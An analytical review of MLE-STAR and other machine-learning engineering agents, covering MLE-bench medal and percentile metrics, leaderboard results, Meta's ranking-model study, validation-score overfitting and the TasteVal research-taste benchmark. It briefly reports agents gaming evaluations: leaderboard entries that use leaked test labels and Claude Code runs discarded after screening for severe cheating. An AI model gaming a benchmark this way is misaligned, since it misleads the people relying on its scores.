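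Whether a submission wins a medal depends partly on how many teams entered the competition and how crowded the top of the leaderboard is. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 306 submissions from AIDE and five variants of it on 17 of the Lite competitions. Of the 31 gold medals, 17 came from a single competition, on detecting insults, where only 50 teams had taken part and a top-five place earned gold. Nine of the 17 competitions produced no medals. In a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams had a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission that scored 0.99996 beat only 88% of the field and won no medal.

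Medal counts can hide large differences. Plain AIDE and one of its variants each won 11 medals in 51 runs, but the variant beat 47% of the human entries on average and plain AIDE only 37%, partly because plain AIDE failed to submit anything valid far more often. Plain AIDE won more gold medals, however, with six to the variant's three.

Ko and colleagues therefore prefer the average percentile, as do the developers of another agent in *AIRA_2* (2026). For an entry ranked *R* among *N*, that paper defines it as

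*P* = 100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1),

so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. Percentiles register progress that falls short of a medal. They can also exaggerate, as Ko and colleagues point out. In a competition on converting written English to its spoken form, accuracy of 96.4% ranks at the 6th percentile and 99.0% at the 47th.

Their agents used a small open model with nine billion parameters and won no medals in many competitions where stronger agents do. But the criticism still applies to MLE-STAR, whose paper gives medal rates and the share of runs above the median but no average percentile. A reader can't tell whether the 24 runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro that finished without a medal came close to one or were far behind.

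### MLE-STAR-Pro and the results of 2026

MLE-STAR's 63.6% was a leading result on the Lite set when the preprint appeared in May 2025. The best entry from that month on OpenAI's leaderboard, AIRA-dojo with OpenAI's o3, had 55.0%. The original MLE-STAR is not on the leaderboard, but two successors are, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro. MLE-STAR-Pro 1.0, from early November 2025, ran for 12 hours and won medals in 66.7% of Lite runs and 38.7% of runs on all 75 competitions. Version 1.5, from later that month, ran for the full 24 hours and reached 68.2% and 44.0%, respectively.

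These entries are the best available indication of how the method performs beyond the easy competitions. Version 1.5 won medals in about a third of runs at medium and high complexity, half its rate on the Lite set. The Lite set is also a poor measure of progress. Between the two versions, the Lite result gained one medal across 66 runs, while the medal rate on medium competitions rose from 25.4% to 34.2%. Both versions are closed source, so outsiders can't tell what changed from the original.

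Other agents have since moved well ahead:

| Agent | Base model | Lite | All 75 | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR-Pro 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 44.0% | Leaderboard |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 59.6% | Leaderboard |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 61.3% | Leaderboard |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% | 62.7% | Leaderboard, marked for known leakage |
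| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 64.4% | Leaderboard |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.3% | 70.2% | Its developers' paper |
| Disarray | Four models combined | 90.9% | 77.8% | Leaderboard, marked for known leakage |

OpenAI applies the leakage mark when an agent's developers disclose that it uses leaked test labels. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the top two entries, Disarray and LoongFlow, were the only ones with the mark. The highest unmarked score on all 75 competitions was then 61.3%. *ScienceFlow*, from August 2026, reproduces a newer version of the leaderboard in which Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro has 64.4%, just ahead of MARS+, an extended version of *MARS*, at 62.7%. The Huawei team reports 70.2% for its own agent and gives 65.3% as the best earlier result, which omits Disarray.

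Famou-Agent 2.0 used the same base model as MLE-STAR-Pro 1.5 and had the same 24 hours, but scored nearly 16 points higher on the full benchmark. This is strong evidence that scaffolds still mattered in late 2025. The best agents are now hard to tell apart on the Lite set, where several are tied at 80.3%, or 53 medals in 66 runs, while their results on all 75 competitions range from 61% to 70%.

The highest figures without a leakage mark come from outside the leaderboard. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, report medals in 90.9% of the Lite competitions and 80.0% of all 75 for their agent PRAXIST, which runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on Claude Opus 4.8. Although it wasn't built for Kaggle, it won medals in 81.8% and 73.3% respectively, well above any MLE-STAR result.

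Those percentages were obtained under more generous conditions than MLE-STAR's. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark once instead of three times, used H100 processors, and allowed 36 hours instead of 24 for five of the tasks. For PRAXIST, they report the attempt with the highest official score on each task, after excluding contaminated attempts. MLE-STAR must submit one program per run without knowing its test score. Li and colleagues decline to compare their results with the public leaderboard. They also discarded some of Claude Code's work after screening for severe cheating, which left five of its 75 tasks without a score.

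## What MLE-STAR implies for automating machine-learning engineering

Yoon and Nam expect MLE-STAR to be useful well beyond Kaggle. They argue that it could make machine learning easier for people and organisations to adopt by automating complex tasks. They also expect it to improve automatically, because its search engine will find better models as researchers publish them.

Their case rests on four assumptions:

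- Machine-learning engineering is mostly a search for the program with the best score.
- A program with a better validation score is a better model.
- A scaffold built for this work is worth having.
- Web search keeps the agent up to date.

MLE-STAR's medals can't test the first assumption, because every Kaggle competition comes with its question, data and metric already chosen.

### Who chooses the target

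Someone in a company has to make those choices, and can get them wrong. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) describe a case at Meta where their agents worked on the model that ranks the suggestions people see after tapping a search bar but before typing.

The first version of the system optimised a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. It ran 64 experiments and kept ten changes. But the measure gave too much credit for searches in which people were heading straight to a known destination, which are easy to predict, and gains on it did not reliably carry over to live users. Engineers diagnosed the problem and gave the agents a new objective to minimise:

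*L* = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The downstream error concerns what people do after the click. It got the larger weight because it had tracked live results more closely in earlier experiments.

In the second version, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas in Meta's code and in published research, chose seven, and wrote the code for each. The system trained all seven variants in parallel. Over 31 days it completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 changes, which together reduced *L* by 3.4%. In a live test lasting about a week, the final model raised search volume by 0.23%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.38%. It also made the page slower to appear. Because *L* did not include speed, the agents could not weigh this delay against the gain, and the engineers had to do it themselves.

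This is good evidence that agents can do the search part of the job on a mature commercial system. It took about 360,000 GPU-hours, roughly 3,000 times as many as an average MLE-STAR run on eight processors. Engineers still set the objective, suggested ideas when progress stalled, reviewed the final model and ran the live test. Li and colleagues conclude that the engineer's job becomes directing research, which they think demands deeper expertise.

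That conclusion is a reason to doubt that MLE-STAR will lower the barrier to entry. It could help someone who has clean, labelled data and a clear quantity to predict. But an organisation without engineers would have nobody to notice that it was optimising the wrong thing. Google also expects users to check the licences of the models and other content that MLE-STAR finds, which also requires someone who knows the field.

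The payments company Stripe has used agents to experiment on Radar, its fraud-detection model, and calls this "rapid agent-assisted experimentation". According to Zipline AI's product page *Agentic MLE*, the agents raised Radar's recall (the share of fraudulent payments it catches) by over 8%, while most experiments on Radar raise it by less than 0.1%. Zipline sells a platform for such experiments and lists Stripe among its investors, so it has a commercial interest in reporting success.

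Whether extra recall is worth having also depends on how many good payments the model blocks to get it, a figure that Zipline does not give. Stripe's earlier post, *How we built it*, puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. At that rate, a million payments include about 1,000 fraudulent ones, and a model that wrongly blocks just 0.1% of the others stops 999 good ones. No search over programs can determine how many blocked good payments are acceptable for each extra fraud caught.

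### What a better validation score is worth

Even with the right objective, a validation score is only an estimate. MLE-STAR picks its winner from as many as 51 programs. If all 51 were equally good and each score had an independent error of one percentage point, about the sampling error on Spaceship Titanic, the winner's score would exceed its true accuracy by about 2.2 points on average, purely by luck. The programs share many of the same validation rows, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two programs' errors were 0.75, the excess would fall to about 1.1 points. That is still more than MLE-STAR's lead over AutoGluon on that task, which was less than half a point.

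Toledo and colleagues (2025), who developed the AIRA agents, studied this problem on MLE-bench. According to *ScienceFlow*, they found a gap between validation and test scores that can misdirect the search. An agent that builds each new program on the best one so far, as MLE-STAR does, will spend its next experiments on a program that scored well by luck as readily as on a good one. Leakage is the extreme case, as the demonstration on Spaceship Titanic showed.

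Meta's system has a partial safeguard. Each round includes a control run to measure how much the score moves by chance, and a change has to beat the control run's score by at least 0.0005. Li and colleagues based that threshold on the average difference between earlier control runs, so it is low. If those differences follow a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The agents kept 29.6% of their experiments, so many of the 325 changes may have passed by luck. Li and colleagues treat keeping a change only as a search decision, and they report that some of the kept changes made the objective worse.

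The live test is much stronger evidence because it compares the finished model with the old one on fresh behaviour, regardless of which of the 325 changes produced the improvement. MLE-STAR has no control run and requires no minimum gain. One easy remedy would be to hold back a second set of rows and use it only to choose among the finalists.

### Specialised scaffolds and general agents

Nam and Yoon also helped develop MARS, the later Google agent. *MARS* criticises earlier agents for writing a whole solution as one long script and for ignoring the computation needed to run it. Its comparison table lists MLE-STAR as lacking both modular code and budget-aware search. MLE-STAR's code blocks are sections of a single file, whereas MARS writes separate modules that it can test and reuse. MLE-STAR saves time by training on samples, but it chooses between programs on score alone.

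MARS instead rewards a program according to

*R* = *G* × (*t* / *L*)*ʷ*

Here *G* is the program's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the programs tried so far, *t* is its running time and *L* is now the time limit. The exponent *w* must be negative for the formula to penalise slow programs. With *w* = −0.1 and a ten-hour limit, a one-hour program with *G* = 0.8 gets a reward of 1.01 and a four-hour program with *G* = 0.9 gets 0.99, so the agent ranks the faster one higher despite its lower score. The formula covers the time a program takes to run, not how quickly the finished model responds to users, so it would not have revealed the slowdown at Meta.

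General coding agents have become strong competitors, as Claude Code's medal rate with Opus 4.8 suggests. For a more direct comparison, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, ran nine base models on MLE-bench Lite twice, once in their own scaffold for machine-learning engineering and once in a general coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

| Base model | Specialised scaffold | General coding agent | Difference in points |
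|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% | −4.5 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% | −7.6 |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% | +10.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% | +13.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% | −4.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% | +4.6 |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% | +3.0 |

The specialised scaffold is ahead by only two points on average. For GLM-5.3 and the two GPT models, the difference is one competition out of 22.

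Training the base model made far more difference. MLExpert is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with further training on machine-learning tasks, many of them from past Kaggle competitions, though Du and colleagues excluded any that overlap with MLE-bench. In part of the training, the model received a reward after each experiment, from −1 for a crash to about 2 for a gold-medal score. Training raised the model's medal rate by 35 points in the specialised scaffold and by 27 in Claude Code, so most of the improvement does not depend on the specialised scaffold.

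These results are inconclusive for MLE-STAR, because in Du and colleagues' scaffold the model chooses its own next step, while MLE-STAR prescribes the order of search, ablation and refinement. A fair test would run MLE-STAR and a general coding agent on the same current model, with the same hardware and time limit.

Two studies offer some support for MLE-STAR's design. Toledo and colleagues found that more elaborate search strategies added little as long as the agent had only AIDE's moves of drafting, debugging and improving. Those moves seemed to be the bottleneck, and MLE-STAR changes them while keeping the search simple. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, and an agent that kept building on its best result nearly matched the best tree search. However, more exploratory strategies tended to do better where improvements were rare, so MLE-STAR's approach may suit easy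 competitions better than hard ones.

A scaffold can also fix specific weaknesses. The first version of Meta's system gave the agents their full, unstructured history, and 33.8% of their output was malformed. Shorter, structured context and strict output formats reduced that to 0.8%. Li and colleagues think the design of the loop matters as much as the strength of the model, but they tested the loop with only one base model, so their results don't show which matters more.

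### Keeping up through web search

Yoon and Nam's prediction that MLE-STAR will improve by itself is plausible, but they report no test of it over time. The search can miss a suitable model, as it did with RealMLP, and MLE-STAR's other parts don't change. To be used, a new model has to fit on the available machine, do well on a sample of 30,000 rows, and come with code that the base model can adapt.

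An agent that reads widely can also bring in methods, old or new, that a team has overlooked. Several of the changes that Meta's agents found were ideas its team had never tried, and one used random Fourier features, a technique from a 2007 paper. The base model may have already known this technique, though, so the example doesn't show that the search was necessary.

Testing the prediction on old Kaggle competitions would be awkward, since more of their solutions may appear online each year, and scores could rise simply because the answers became easier to find. A convincing test would keep the base model fixed and let the agent search copies of the web from successive years, with every page about the competition removed.

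### From engineering to research

Even if all four assumptions held, MLE-STAR would still be optimizing a metric that someone else supplied. Research also involves deciding what to study. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures the last two abilities on eight tasks from AI development, such as curating training data and fine-tuning language models.

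The model being tested proposes experiments and reads the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100 processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to do the same job with the same coding agent. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model takes 10 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2.

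Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, but even its lower end is above the human baseline. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Current models can therefore do more than carry out a fixed workflow. Given a problem and a metric, the best of them choose experiments more efficiently than these experts did.

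That result seems to depend heavily on the metric. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the lower figure probably understates the model's ability because the experts in the baseline had the metric. Still, a drop is what one would expect if the models' strength comes partly from having a reliable score to follow.

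The experts also handled noise better. In the strongest human runs, they first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. MLE-STAR's ablation studies have the same weakness, which better base models evidently did not fix.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The better runs mostly combined published methods. But the human experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them also combined published methods. A fixed metric and 40 hours of computing may give anyone little reason to invent something, so this finding is better evidence about the tasks than about a difference between models and people.

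Benchmarks like these also cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks in general and argues that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Meta's study provides such evidence, but only for one ranking model that its engineers had already decided to improve. TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so neither tests whether an agent can choose a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that if this ability improves more slowly than experimental skill, forecasts of AI progress based on their trend will be too high.
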